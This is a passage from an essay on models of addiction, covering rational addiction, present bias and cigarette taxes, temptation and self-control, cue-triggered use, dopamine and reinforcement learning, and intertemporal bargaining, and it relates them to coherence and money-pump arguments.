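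This smoker is coherent by the standards of the theorems. Her taste for the next cigarette changes as the stock builds up, but her ranking of whole streams of consumption does not, so Laibson's monopolist could not money-pump her. If she ranks gambles over those streams by their expected utility, she also satisfies all four axioms. She may well end up with bad lungs and less money than a nonsmoker, but she gets something she values more in exchange.

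### Price rises that smokers see coming

A planner cuts down before an announced price rise and a myopic smoker doesn't, so one can test for planning. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, did this with annual cigarette sales per person in US states from 1955 to 1985. From a version of the planner's problem they derived the equation

C_t = θC_{t−1} + δθC_{t+1} − γP_t + other influences

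where C_t is consumption in year t, P_t is the price and δ is the discount factor. A positive θ means that smoking in one year goes together with smoking in the next. For myopic smokers, the term for next year's consumption would drop out. Estimating the equation directly would be misleading, because a lasting source of stress could raise smoking in several neighboring years without anyone planning ahead. They therefore used past and future prices to pick out the changes in past and future smoking that prices had caused.

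Becker, Grossman and Murphy found that a permanent 10% price rise cut smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. A one-year rise cut smoking by 3% in that year, by 1.5% in the year after and by about 0.7% in the year before. In the version they published in 1994, the long-run response to price was still almost twice the short-run one, so a higher cigarette tax eventually brings in considerably less extra revenue than at first.

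The 0.7% figure is the evidence for planning, and there are reasons to distrust it. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, point out that of 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures enacted only 8 at least a year in advance, so most smokers could hardly have known what next year's tax would be. Slow trends could also produce the result. If taxes are rising gradually in states where smoking is declining anyway, a higher tax next year will go with less smoking this year. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state to have its own trend, the relationship reversed, and a higher tax next year went with more consumption this year.

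Sales are also a poor measure of smoking just before a tax rise, because people stock up. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales went from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6.

Gruber and Köszegi's own test uses the months between a tax rise's enactment and its start, a gap of at least a month in 68 cases. To measure smoking itself, they used birth certificates, which cover about 4 million births a year and in most states had recorded how much the mother smoked since 1989. Mothers smoked less after their state enacted a higher tax but before it took effect. An announced price rise of 10% cut their smoking in advance by an estimated 1.8%, and the effect was about a fifth smaller when each state was allowed its own trend. New mothers are not typical smokers, and some may have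 been less willing to admit to smoking after public debate about the tax. The result is still much better evidence of planning than the annual figures, and it is hard to reconcile with smokers who ignore the future, though it does not show that they follow one consistent plan.

### The same purchases from a present-biased smoker

To make this point, Gruber and Köszegi kept Becker and Murphy's account of how past smoking affects utility and changed only the discounting. Their smoker at time t maximizes

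U_t + β(δU_{t+1} + δ²U_{t+2} + …)

where U_t is utility in period t. If β is 1, this is the consistent planner. If β is lower, every later period loses some extra weight, as it did for Laibson's trader.

The table shows the value of smoking on both days of the two-day example, compared with never smoking, at three announced prices for day 2. The patient planner gives both days full weight. The impatient planner discounts exponentially, halving the value of anything for each day of delay. The present-biased smoker counts the current day in full and all later days at half.

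| Smoker and day of judgment | Price stays at 3 | Price rises to 5 | Price rises to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient planner, on either day | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Impatient planner, the day before | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Impatient planner, on day 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Present-biased smoker, the day before | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Present-biased smoker, on day 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

On day 1, the impatient planner and the present-biased smoker get the same figures at every price, so they buy the same cigarettes, and both abstain when they hear of a rise to 8. A researcher who sees only their purchases can't tell them apart, even by how they respond to future prices. But on the day before, if the price is going to rise to 5, the impatient planner is content with her plan to smoke, while the present-biased smoker would prefer not to smoke the next day but knows she will.

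With more than two days, the discounting patterns differ, because β reduces the weight of all later periods equally while δ reduces it further with each period. Gruber and Köszegi show that one could in principle estimate both by comparing how smokers respond to price changes one month away, two months away and so on, but they didn't have the data to do it. Even after they pooled all the months between enactment and start, the estimated response was only 2.3 times its standard error, which is too imprecise to break down by delay.

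The difference matters a great deal for taxes. Suppose the price on day 2 will be 5, and the government adds a tax of slightly more than 1 to the day 1 cigarette. Both smokers now abstain. Judged from the day before, the tax makes the present-biased smoker better off by 0.5 and the impatient planner worse off by 0.5. If all smokers are consistent planners, the only reason for a special tax on cigarettes is the harm to other people. Gruber notes in an article for a more general audience that, by most measures, this harm is fairly small in money terms, since smokers who die early often pay Social Security taxes for a lifetime and collect little of their pension.

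If smokers are present-biased, the best cigarette tax also depends on the harm they do to their own later selves. Gruber and Köszegi put this harm at about $30 per pack, based on a value of $6.4 million for a worker's life and the finding that smokers die 6.1 years early on average. With a β of 0.9 over a month, a smoker gives later harm 10% too little weight, so she neglects about $3 of the cost of each pack. The best tax is somewhat lower than $3, because a smoker who foresees her own behavior already smokes less to influence what she will do later. They estimate it at $1 a pack or more, on top of any tax for harm to others, when state and federal taxes together averaged 65 cents. It would be higher for naive smokers.

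These figures depend on two choices that the smoking data can't settle. Gruber and Köszegi chose the β of 0.9 as a cautious reading of psychological experiments rather than estimating it from smokers. They also judged welfare by the smoker's long-run preferences, the ones she would use today to vote on a tax that starts tomorrow. Judging welfare by her desire to smoke now would lead to a smaller tax.

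### Paying for a smaller menu

So far, a wish to have cigarettes out of reach has been the mark of the present-biased smoker. A consistent planner in Becker and Murphy's sense gains nothing from losing an option, since she can simply not choose it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, drop the assumption that an unchosen option is harmless. Their agent first chooses a menu, say in the morning, and later chooses an item from it. A menu A has the value

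U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the items in A. The function u gives the value of an item when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent picks the item x with the highest u + v. Resisting costs her the difference between v for the most tempting item on the menu and v for the item she picks.

Suppose going without a cigarette has u = 10 and a temptation value of v = 0. Smoking one has u = 5, with v = 3 if the smoker's craving is mild and v = 8 if it is strong.

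| Menu | Mild craving | Strong craving |
|---|---|---|
| Going without | 10 | 10 |
| Going without, or a cigarette | 7 (goes without) | 5 (smokes) |
| A cigarette | 5 | 5 |

With both items on the menu, the mildly tempted smoker compares 10 + 0 for going without with 5 + 3 for smoking. She goes without, which takes 3 in effort. The strongly tempted smoker compares 10 + 0 with 5 + 8 and smokes, because resisting would have taken 8 in effort and gained her only 5. To have the cigarette taken off the menu, the first smoker would give up as much as 3 and the second as much as 5.

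Neither woman changes her mind between morning and evening. Gul and Pesendorfer show that an agent's ranking of menus has this form exactly when it satisfies completeness, transitivity, versions of continuity and independence for menus, and a further axiom called set betweenness. Under set betweenness, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. An agent without temptations would value the combined menu exactly as highly as A, but set betweenness also allows the added options to make it worse than A.

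Gul and Pesendorfer also consider the limiting case in which resisting is so hard that the agent always takes the most tempting item. She then behaves as in a model that the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1955, in which the agent's preferences really do change between the two periods. In a later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), they show that in finite settings their time-consistent model covers all the behavior that models of time inconsistency generate, and also allows for people who resist. So even if we knew all of a smoker's choices, including what she would pay to restrict them, we might still be able to describe her either as one stable agent or as several who disagree.

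The model treats going without a cigarette while a pack lies in the drawer as a different outcome from going without when there is no pack. A skeptic may suspect that this merely redescribes an inconsistent agent as a consistent one, as Shah did to show that any behavior maximizes some utility function. But cravings are unpleasant, so it's reasonable to care about the difference, and the distinction passes Gustafsson's test for telling outcomes apart. The model can also be wrong. If two temptations together are worse than either alone, a smoker might prefer either a room with only cigarettes or a room with only whisky to a room with both, which violates set betweenness. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that such cases are plausible, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that the axiom is too restrictive. Violating it would not make the agent incoherent,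 because none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms corresponds to it.

The mildly tempted smoker pays to remove a cigarette that she wouldn't have smoked. If only her health and money matter, her strategy is dominated, because she would have been better off keeping the money. If the effort of resisting matters too, she is better off paying any price below 3 to avoid it.

A neighbor could still take advantage of her by leaving a pack on her doorstep every morning and charging her 2 to take it away. This isn't a money pump, because she never agreed to have the cigarettes there. Coherent preferences don't protect any agent from someone who makes her worse off and then charges her to undo it.

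### Bets, deposits and gym contracts

Smokers sometimes pay to restrict themselves. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make not smoking less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking less attractive. A consistent planner may well want a quitting aid but has no use for a self-control device. In one study they cite, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Others bet with friends that they would quit. Yuengert (1999), in *Rational Choice with Passion*, adds that people buy small packs at a higher price per cigarette, and objects that the rational addiction model cannot explain why addicts restrict their own options in these ways.

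Evidence from financial markets is less favorable to the idea that people want to bind themselves. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, proves that the prices of assets people can resell cannot show whether preferences are time-inconsistent, since traders would exploit any difference between today's price and the one they expect tomorrow. Assets that people must hold to the end could show it, because time-inconsistent investors would pay extra for the commitment. Such assets would then have unusually low returns, and nobody would hold them together with long-term savings they can cash in early. Kocherlakota looked at education and individual retirement accounts in the United States and found neither pattern. Almost everyone with these assets also had money in the bank or a house to borrow against. However, the model assumes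 no uncertainty, and a time-inconsistent person might keep money in the bank in case of illness or job loss.

In a field experiment in the Philippines, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) offered randomly chosen smokers a commitment contract, a savings account in which they could deposit money for six months. They got the money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine; otherwise it went to charity. About 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed up. Those offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer worked only through those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points, so for most of them the contract did not determine whether they quit.

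The persistence fits Becker and Murphy's idea of a stock that wears off, since a smoker who has gone six months without cigarettes may no longer crave them enough to start again. But their planner would not have risked the deposit, because she gets back at most what she put in.

Some of the 89% who declined may also be inconsistent planners, because a naive smoker sees no need for a contract. Gruber and Köszegi report that 56% of high school seniors who smoked said they wouldn't be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

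Demand was higher in a three-week experiment on alcohol. In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) studied 229 low-income men in India and paid some of them more on days when a breathalyzer showed they were sober. The payments made them more likely to be sober during the day, and their savings rose by about 50%. When men could choose between these payments and unconditional money, more than half were willing to give up money to keep the incentive to stay sober. A consistent planner would have taken the unconditional money and stayed sober or not as he liked.

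There are reasons to be cautious about taking a choice of commitment at face value, as both experiments do. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalized them for going to the gym too little. Many accepted, and the contracts led them to exercise more. But the researchers also offered contracts that penalized going too often, and about half of those who took the contract for more visits also took one for fewer. It is hard to see what self-control problem would make someone want both. Take-up was also only weakly related to separate measures of time inconsistency, and demand fell when people received information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency. It seems that some people accept such contracts because they misjudge what the contracts are worth, or because the offer sounds like a good idea.

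This weakens the inference from buying commitment to having a self-control problem, although it doesn't show that the Indian drinkers or the Filipino smokers were confused. Gym visits are not addictive in the way that nicotine is, and a man who has watched himself drink away his wages may know what he is buying. Researchers could test for such confusion by offering smokers a contract that pays them nothing and penalizes them for quitting. If many accepted, demand for the ordinary contract would be correspondingly weaker evidence of a self-control problem.

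### Coherent and addicted

Two of the three models, Becker and Murphy's and Gul and Pesendorfer's, describe addicts who satisfy the axioms, which matters more for the coherence argument than which model fits most smokers. If capable agents tend to become coherent because incoherence leaves them worse off, that gives neither of these smokers a reason to stop. A very capable version of Becker and Murphy's smoker would be better at forecasting prices, finding cheap cigarettes and timing her attempts to quit, and she might still smoke for the rest of her life.

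The coherent smoker could be a profitable customer too, even without a money pump. Becker and colleagues observed that American cigarette makers apparently raised their prices in the 1980s because they expected smoking to keep declining. Firms in perfect competition could not do this, but it makes sense for a seller with market power over people who already smoke. A coherent smoker who pays the higher price still prefers buying at that price to going without. Satisfying the axioms keeps her from making trades that leave her worse off by her own ranking, but doesn't determine how much of the gain from trade goes to the seller.

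Paying for commitment also can't prove that someone is incoherent, since Gul and Pesendorfer's smoker pays for it while holding a single ranking that never changes. Her payment does show that at least one of three assumptions is false: that she cares only about what she consumes, that she always ranks it the same way, and that she understands the offer. Anyone predicting what she will do next has to decide which assumption fails, because each failure suggests a different remedy. If her later selves disagree with her, she should want a binding contract. If temptation is unpleasant in itself, she would do better with a treatment that removes the craving, which would also save her the effort of resisting. If she misunderstood the offer, a clearer explanation may be enough to make her decline it.

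All three models assume that a smoker who lights a cigarette is taking what she ranks highest at that moment, all things considered. The planner is following her best plan, the present-biased smoker is doing what today's self prefers, and the tempted smoker has judged that resisting isn't worth the effort. Some smokers would reject this assumption. Yuengert objects that people who report regret about addictive goods often mean that they regretted the choice while they were making it, not that they learned something later or changed their minds.

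## The addict who acts against their own judgment

The pharmacologist Avram Goldstein described an addicted man who rushed out of his house to find heroin, as though some outside force were driving him, while knowing it would be a disaster. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Bernheim and Rangel took such accounts seriously and assumed, unlike Becker and Murphy, that addicts often use drugs by mistake, know they are prone to these mistakes, and try to manage them.

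### Hot and cold evenings

Bernheim and Rangel's addict is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode, she considers all her options and correctly foresees the consequences, including her own lapses. In the hot mode, she takes the drug, whatever she would otherwise choose. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), which presents an earlier version of the model, makes clear that her preferences are the same in both modes. Cues such as a smell or a television commercial narrow her attention to the drug and the high, so she fails to consider options she would prefer.

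Each period of the model has four steps:

1. She starts in the cold mode, in an addictive state s that summarizes her past use, and decides how to spend the period. She can expose herself to cues (by going to a party, say), avoid them (by staying home to read), or enter rehabilitation, which is less pleasant but makes the drug unavailable.
2. Chance determines which cues she meets. The probability that they trigger the hot mode depends on her choice in step 1 and tends to rise with s.
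3. If she is still in the cold mode, she decides whether to use the drug. If she is in the hot mode, she uses it unless she is in rehabilitation.
4. Using raises s by one, up to a maximum. Abstaining lowers it by one, but never back to the state of someone who has not tried the drug.

In the cold mode she picks the plan with the highest value of

u + σb + δ[(1 − σ)V(s − 1) + σV(s + 1)]

where u is the value of how she spends the period, b is the immediate benefit of the drug, δ is her discount factor, and V is the value of starting the next period in a given state. The probability that she uses, σ, is 1 if she plans to use and 0 in rehabilitation. If she plans to abstain anywhere else, σ is the chance of the hot mode.

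Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dose brings her pleasure worth 2 but harm worth 8 in later periods, leaving her 6 worse off. A party is worth 5 to her, an evening at home 3 and rehabilitation 1. When cues affect her weakly, she has a 50% chance of entering the hot mode at the party and a 10% chance at home. When they affect her strongly, the chances rise to 80% and 40%.

| Plan | Weak cues | Strong cues |
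|---|---|---|
| Party, and use | −1 | −1 |
| Party, and try to abstain | 2 | 0.2 |
| Home, and try to abstain | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Rehabilitation | 1 | 1 |

With weak cues she stays home and still uses on one evening in ten. With strong cues she checks into rehabilitation because she can't act on her cravings there, even if they are no milder. If her life were already so bad that another dose would lower her later well-being by only 1, her best plan would be to go to the party and use, which Bernheim and Rangel call resignation.

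The model fits a pattern that is hard to explain as a weighing of advantages and disadvantages. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, point out that many addicts relapse after the worst of withdrawal is over, when they have already endured most of the hardship of quitting.

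The resulting policies differ from those for a present-biased smoker. Gruber and Köszegi wanted a cigarette tax higher than the harm to others would justify, because their smoker always neglects the future but still responds to prices. A tax doesn't change what Bernheim and Rangel's addict does in the hot mode. With weak cues, if a tax costs her 3 per dose, she still stays at home and uses one evening in ten, and she is 0.3 worse off on average. The tax also takes the most from people unlucky with cues, many of whom are already poor. The best tax may therefore be lower than the harm to others would justify, and in some circumstances the 2002 version favors a subsidy.

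One advantage of a ban over a tax is that it makes drugs hard to get at short notice, which hinders impulsive use more than planned use. But an addict in the hot mode may then go on a dangerous search for them. Bernheim and Rangel see more promise in measures that don't restrict deliberate users, such as letting gamblers ban themselves from casinos, or filling prescriptions for a drug only on the day after the request. Information can help people decide whether to start, but an addict who already knows the risks may still enter the hot mode.

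### Wanting without liking

All of this depends on treating the dose as a mistake, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can never prove it is one, because an economist can always say that the addict's tastes change when a cue appears. Bernheim and Rangel compare addicts to American visitors in London who look left before stepping into the street and get hit by traffic from the right. Nobody infers that these visitors prefer being hit, because we know what they were trying to do and how they missed the traffic. Showing that the dose is a mistake requires similar evidence of how the addict's decision goes wrong.

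Much of that evidence comes from research on dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. Until the 1990s, most researchers thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount the experiments that changed their minds. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure their pleasure separately from whether they seek out food. Berridge's team used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that acts on other brain chemicals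 increased their liking for sweetness.

In the reverse experiment, stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without making them like it more. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting," a pull toward a reward and its cues, but not "liking," the pleasure of getting the reward. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use can make the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to drug cues for months or years. Their wanting then grows even if their liking stays the same or declines, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal ends.

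In one study, cocaine users could press two buttons, one for a very small dose of cocaine and the other for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. This is good evidence that people can pursue a drug without enjoying it. These users weren't acting against their own judgment, though, because they didn't know what they were choosing. Goldstein's man did know, but the evidence in his case is still mostly his own testimony.

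Berridge and Aldridge distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in producing a choice, from the utility a person predicts, experiences or remembers. They argue that cue-triggered cravings change decision utility in particular. The formula for expected utility has only one number for each outcome. If these quantities differ in an addict, we may learn little about what she expects to enjoy by fitting a utility function to her choices.

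### A prediction error that never reaches zero

Drugs could inflate wanting through the way the brain learns from rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to predict in each situation. After each trial it computes

error = reward − prediction

and adds a fraction of the error to its prediction. Once the prediction is right, the error is zero and learning stops. Dopamine cells behave as if they carried this error, since they fire at a surprising reward but not at one that a cue has already announced.

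Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the user expected it. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modeled this by adding a surge D that prediction can't cancel:

error = the larger of (reward − prediction + D) and D

The table compares food and a drug, each with a reward of 10. The agent corrects its prediction by half the error each time. The drug's surge is 2, and there is no discounting, for simplicity.

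| Trial | Food: prediction | Food: error | Drug: prediction | Drug: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 10.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 9.38 | 0.63 | 11.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 9.69 | 0.31 | 12.5 | 2 |

The prediction for food settles at 10. For the drug, the error never falls below 2, so the prediction rises by 1 on every trial from the fourth onward. By the twentieth trial, the prediction for the drug is 26.5, although its reward is still only 10. The agent will then tend to choose the drug over food worth 20.

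In Redish's simulations, agents with more drug experience were more likely to choose the drug, but a larger alternative reward still drew them away. Higher costs also reduced their drug use, but reduced their pursuit of natural rewards more. Redish doubted that learned value grows without limit, and he found similar behavior when he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, which kept all values finite.

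The model also predicted that blocking, a well-known effect in animal learning, would not occur with cocaine. If an animal has learned that a tone announces food, and the experimenter then presents a light together with the tone, the animal learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. Under the model, cocaine always produces an error, so the animal should learn about the light too. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking did occur with cocaine.

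Their result counts against an error that never goes away, but it is compatible with a weaker model. If we drop the rule that the error can't fall below D, the prediction for the drug in the example settles at 12 and the error shrinks to zero. Blocking would then occur, and the agent would still expect a fifth more than it gets. Bernheim and Rangel need only an exaggerated forecast of this kind.

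Later researchers changed the model in other ways. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes a revision in which dopamine signals reward relative to a running average and drug use shifts the baseline. If the baseline rises by as much as the surge, the permanent error disappears. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, combine what the agent has learned about a cue with its brain state when it meets the cue again, so wanting can jump without further learning. Redish himself stopped explaining addiction by a runaway error alone. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) propose that addiction can result from faults at several points in how people make decisions.

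### Compulsion or choice

Addicts respond to incentives much weaker than the threat of death. When researchers let people choose between cocaine and money, they take less cocaine as the sum of money rises. Contingency management, which rewards patients with vouchers for drug-free urine tests, relies on the same response and has had real but incomplete success. The psychologist William James quoted an alcoholic who said he could not keep himself from going for a keg of rum even if a cannon were constantly firing between him and it, but Holton and Berridge (2014) note in *Addiction between compulsion and choice* that James may have made him up.

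Animals are less compulsive about drugs than older experiments suggested. In those experiments, rats with free access to cocaine sometimes ignored food and kept taking the drug until they died. But *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) reports that most rats prefer water sweetened with saccharin to cocaine. Rats appeared to prefer cocaine in another test, pressing a lever more times for it than for sweet water when each reward required more presses than the last. But cocaine is a stimulant, and several doses in quick succession make a rat more active. When the experimenters added a ten-minute pause after each reward, the rats' effort for cocaine fell to about the level of their effort for sweet water.

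The psychologist Gene Heyman argues from findings like these that addiction is a disorder of choice. He also cites surveys in which most people who were once addicted had stopped, usually without treatment. He thinks addicts compare using today with not using today and ignore how each use affects later days. Suppose a sober day is worth 10, the drug adds 3 to any day, and each day of use takes 1 from each of the next ten. Using looks better in every daily comparison, yet a person who uses every day ends up with days worth 3. She could quit by comparing a life with the drug to a life without it, and a new job or a child may prompt her to make that comparison.

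The philosopher Hanna Pickard puts more weight on what people use drugs for. *Alternative Models of Addiction* (Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, 2015) collects work that treats drug use as a means to ends the person desires. Pickard argues that someone in distress, with few other sources of relief, may have a strong reason to keep using. And if a voucher or the threat of losing custody of a child can make a person abstain, she was already able to abstain.

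Bernheim and Rangel can explain some of the evidence about incentives, because their addict responds to incentives in the cold mode. If a dose becomes expensive enough, she enters rehabilitation, so her use falls even though no price changes what she does in the hot mode. The laboratory choices are harder for them to explain, because people there are offered the drug and take the money instead. They could reply that a laboratory doesn't trigger the hot mode the way a familiar bar would. Context certainly matters, since Robinson and Berridge report that flight attendants who smoke typically have no cravings on a long flight until it is nearly over. But Redish's model explains the choices more simply, because in it a large enough sum of money can outweigh the drug's learned value. It also predicts that vouchers will work best early in an addiction.

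Robinson and Berridge respond to evidence of recovery by saying that their theory covers only some drug users. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who abuse drugs in their twenties stop by their thirties or forties, perhaps because they never became strongly sensitized. This reply would be circular if the only sign of sensitization were a failure to quit. They need an independent measure, and some studies find that stronger brain responses to drug cues predict relapse. Bernheim and Rangel's model did not explicitly consider recovery without treatment. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* adds an unconscious appraisal of past and expected consequences, which strengthens the addict's control and makes drug use less rewarding as she ages.

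Part of the dispute is about what "compulsion" means. James's alcoholic is compulsive in the sense that no incentive would stop him, and the evidence shows that few addicts are like that. Goldstein's man is compulsive in a second sense, because he acted against his own judgment. He might still have stayed home if someone had offered him enough money. Persisting despite severe consequences doesn't show that someone is acting against their own judgment. Redish mentions the poet Osip Mandelstam, who kept writing after Stalin had sent him to the gulag, presumably because he thought it worth doing.

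Addicts' responses to vouchers and prices therefore can't show whether they act against their own judgment. Pickard's argument comes closer to answering that question, because a person for whom the drug is the best relief available may endorse taking it, and may later express regret because a doctor or spouse expects it. This could be true of many addicts, or of one addict on some evenings but not others. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that drug use is sometimes a mistake and sometimes rational.

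### What a money pump shows about an addict

Suppose the addict in the earlier example keeps her supply at home, and a locksmith offers her a box that costs £2 to lock in the morning and £10 to open in the evening. In the cold mode she wants the drug out of reach, so she pays the £2. In the evening a cue puts her in the hot mode, and she pays the £10 and takes the drug. She is £12 poorer and has used as much as she would have without the box, and the locksmith can make the same offer the next day.

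If she foresees this, she can refuse to rent the box, as a sophisticated discounter refuses the first of two swaps. She will look for a box that nobody can open before morning. But if a dealer finds her in the hot mode, he needs only one trade rather than a series, because a single dose leaves her 6 worse off by her own ranking, not counting the price.

The scholar who kept paying the dean had a reason to revise at least one preference, because each swap expressed a preference and together they formed a cycle. The addict can accept that she has lost money without finding any preference to revise. On Bernheim and Rangel's account, she ranked abstaining above using all along, even while she was handing over the £10, so only the morning's payment expressed a preference. The pump reveals a fault in how her ranking leads to action, which the axioms don't cover.

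Someone who treats preferences as dispositions to choose, as Bales does, would say instead that she prefers the drug when a cue is present and prefers abstaining when none is. These preferences needn't violate any axiom if we count the cue as part of the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel have a partial answer that works even if the hot mode does bring its own preferences. If we weight her preferences by how much of the time she has them, and the hot mode lasts only moments, the result is close to her cold preferences. Yet a single dose may have lasting effects, so those moments can shape the rest of her life. Her cold ranking could then be a good guide to what is best for her while predicting her behavior poorly.

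The two descriptions also suggest different ways to change her behavior. If she paid that evening because of a preference she had never compared with her others, pointing out the £12 loss might be enough to make her reconsider. If she paid because of an attraction that the drug has inflated, she may know about the loss and still feel the same pull the next evening. Bernheim and Rangel think that an addict can sometimes override the impulse by reasoning, but can't consciously correct the process that produces it. Reflection can still help her indirectly. Recovering addicts move away from places where they used to take drugs, take naltrexone to dull the high from heroin, and go to support meetings where they learn nothing new but keep their minds on the consequences.

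A more capable addict would presumably be better at arranging such defenses in the cold mode, which gives some support to the premise that capable agents avoid dominated strategies. But she might also be better at getting around them. Robinson and Berridge reject the idea that addiction is merely a habit, partly because addicts are so ingenious at raising money, finding a supplier and negotiating a purchase. An agent can be goal-directed in pursuing an outcome against its own judgment, and greater capability would help it achieve that outcome.

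## Successive selves that bargain with one another

Recovering addicts often rely on distance, medicine or a locked door, but some people quit without such aids while the drug is still within reach. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks they do it by changing what they take to be at stake in a single choice. *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* (Ainslie and Monterosso, 2003) describes a person as a series of selves, each of which wants its own reward now and wants the later selves to hold out. The person resists because she treats today's choice as a precedent and expects that if she gives in today, she will give in tomorrow as well. The paper rejects the idea of the will as an executive that stands above a person's desires and picks among them.

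### Reversals in people and pigeons

The theory depends on preferences that reverse as a reward comes near, like the hyperbolic agent's switch from 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, and there is good evidence for such reversals. In an experiment by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein, more than 90% of participants switched from a smaller, earlier sum of cash to a larger, later one when the delay to both increased. In another study, most people did the same with breaks from an irritating noise. Pigeons' preferences also reverse. A few of Ainslie's pigeons consistently took a small amount of food at once over a larger amount later, but also pecked a key in advance that removed the small option.

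Ainslie (2021) reports in *Willpower with and without effort* that about half of adults make financial choices that fit an exponential curve better than a hyperbolic one. He presumes that these adults were hyperbolic discounters as children and have learned to compensate. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test on adults, because the theory can then explain their choices whether or not they reverse their preferences.

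One could test the coherence argument directly by showing people that their preference reversals expose them to a money pump and seeing whether they revise their preferences. Ainslie (2017) noted that nobody had tried this. He doubted that it would help much, since people who complain of weak willpower already know about their reversals. He compared the pull of a near reward to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer understands it.

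### Two choices decided at once

Suppose the choice between 16 today and 30 tomorrow comes up again two days later, and the agent considers both occasions today. The table gives the value of each plan for the hyperbolic agent, which weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t), and for the exponential agent, which halves a reward's value for each day of delay.

| Plan | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
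| Take the 16 both times | 21.3 | 20 |
| Wait for the 30 both times | 22.5 | 18.75 |
| Take the 16 today, wait next time | 23.5 | 19.75 |
| Wait today, take the 16 next time | 20.3 | 19 |

If the agent considers only the first choice, it prefers 16 today to 30 tomorrow, because their discounted values are 16 and 15. But if it has to make the same choice both times, waiting is better, with a total value of 22.5 against 21.3. On the second occasion the smaller reward has weight 1/3 and the larger one 1/4, so the extra day reduces the reward's value by a quarter instead of half. Bundling the two choices doesn't change the exponential agent's preference, because it multiplies the values of always taking the smaller reward and always waiting by the same 1.25.

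The hyperbolic agent's favorite plan, however, is to take the 16 today and start waiting next time. Ainslie acknowledges that the agent will always choose such a plan if it thinks it can carry it out. People who mean to start their diet tomorrow have a plan like this. An experimenter can rule it out by making the agent settle both choices at once, but a person on her own can do so only by believing that if she takes the 16 today, she will probably take it next time too.

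We can also use these figures to calculate how strong this belief must be. Waiting today leaves her worse off by 1. Waiting next time is worth 2.17 to her today (7.5 less 5.33), so waiting today is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of waiting next time by more than 46 percentage points. The required increase is smaller in a longer series. If she looks four choices ahead, the gains from waiting at all of them add up to 6.65, so today's choice needs to raise the chance of waiting at each by just over 15 points.

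Ainslie compares the selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Later selves cannot punish earlier ones, so Ainslie once adapted the comparison in a game for a conference audience. He would go along the rows and ask each person, once, to say "defect," which earned that person one euro, or "cooperate," which earned everyone in the room ten cents. A player who cared only about her own winnings had a reason to cooperate only if she thought it would lead more than nine later players to cooperate.

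Ainslie told the audience that he would stop at an unpredictable point. This matters because a player who is known to be last has no reason to cooperate. The player before knows this and has no reason either, and so on back to the front row. Likewise, an agent who knows that the second choice is the last also knows that it will then take the 16, whatever it does today. Two choices are enough if the agent can bind itself, but a rule it enforces on itself needs a series without a known end.

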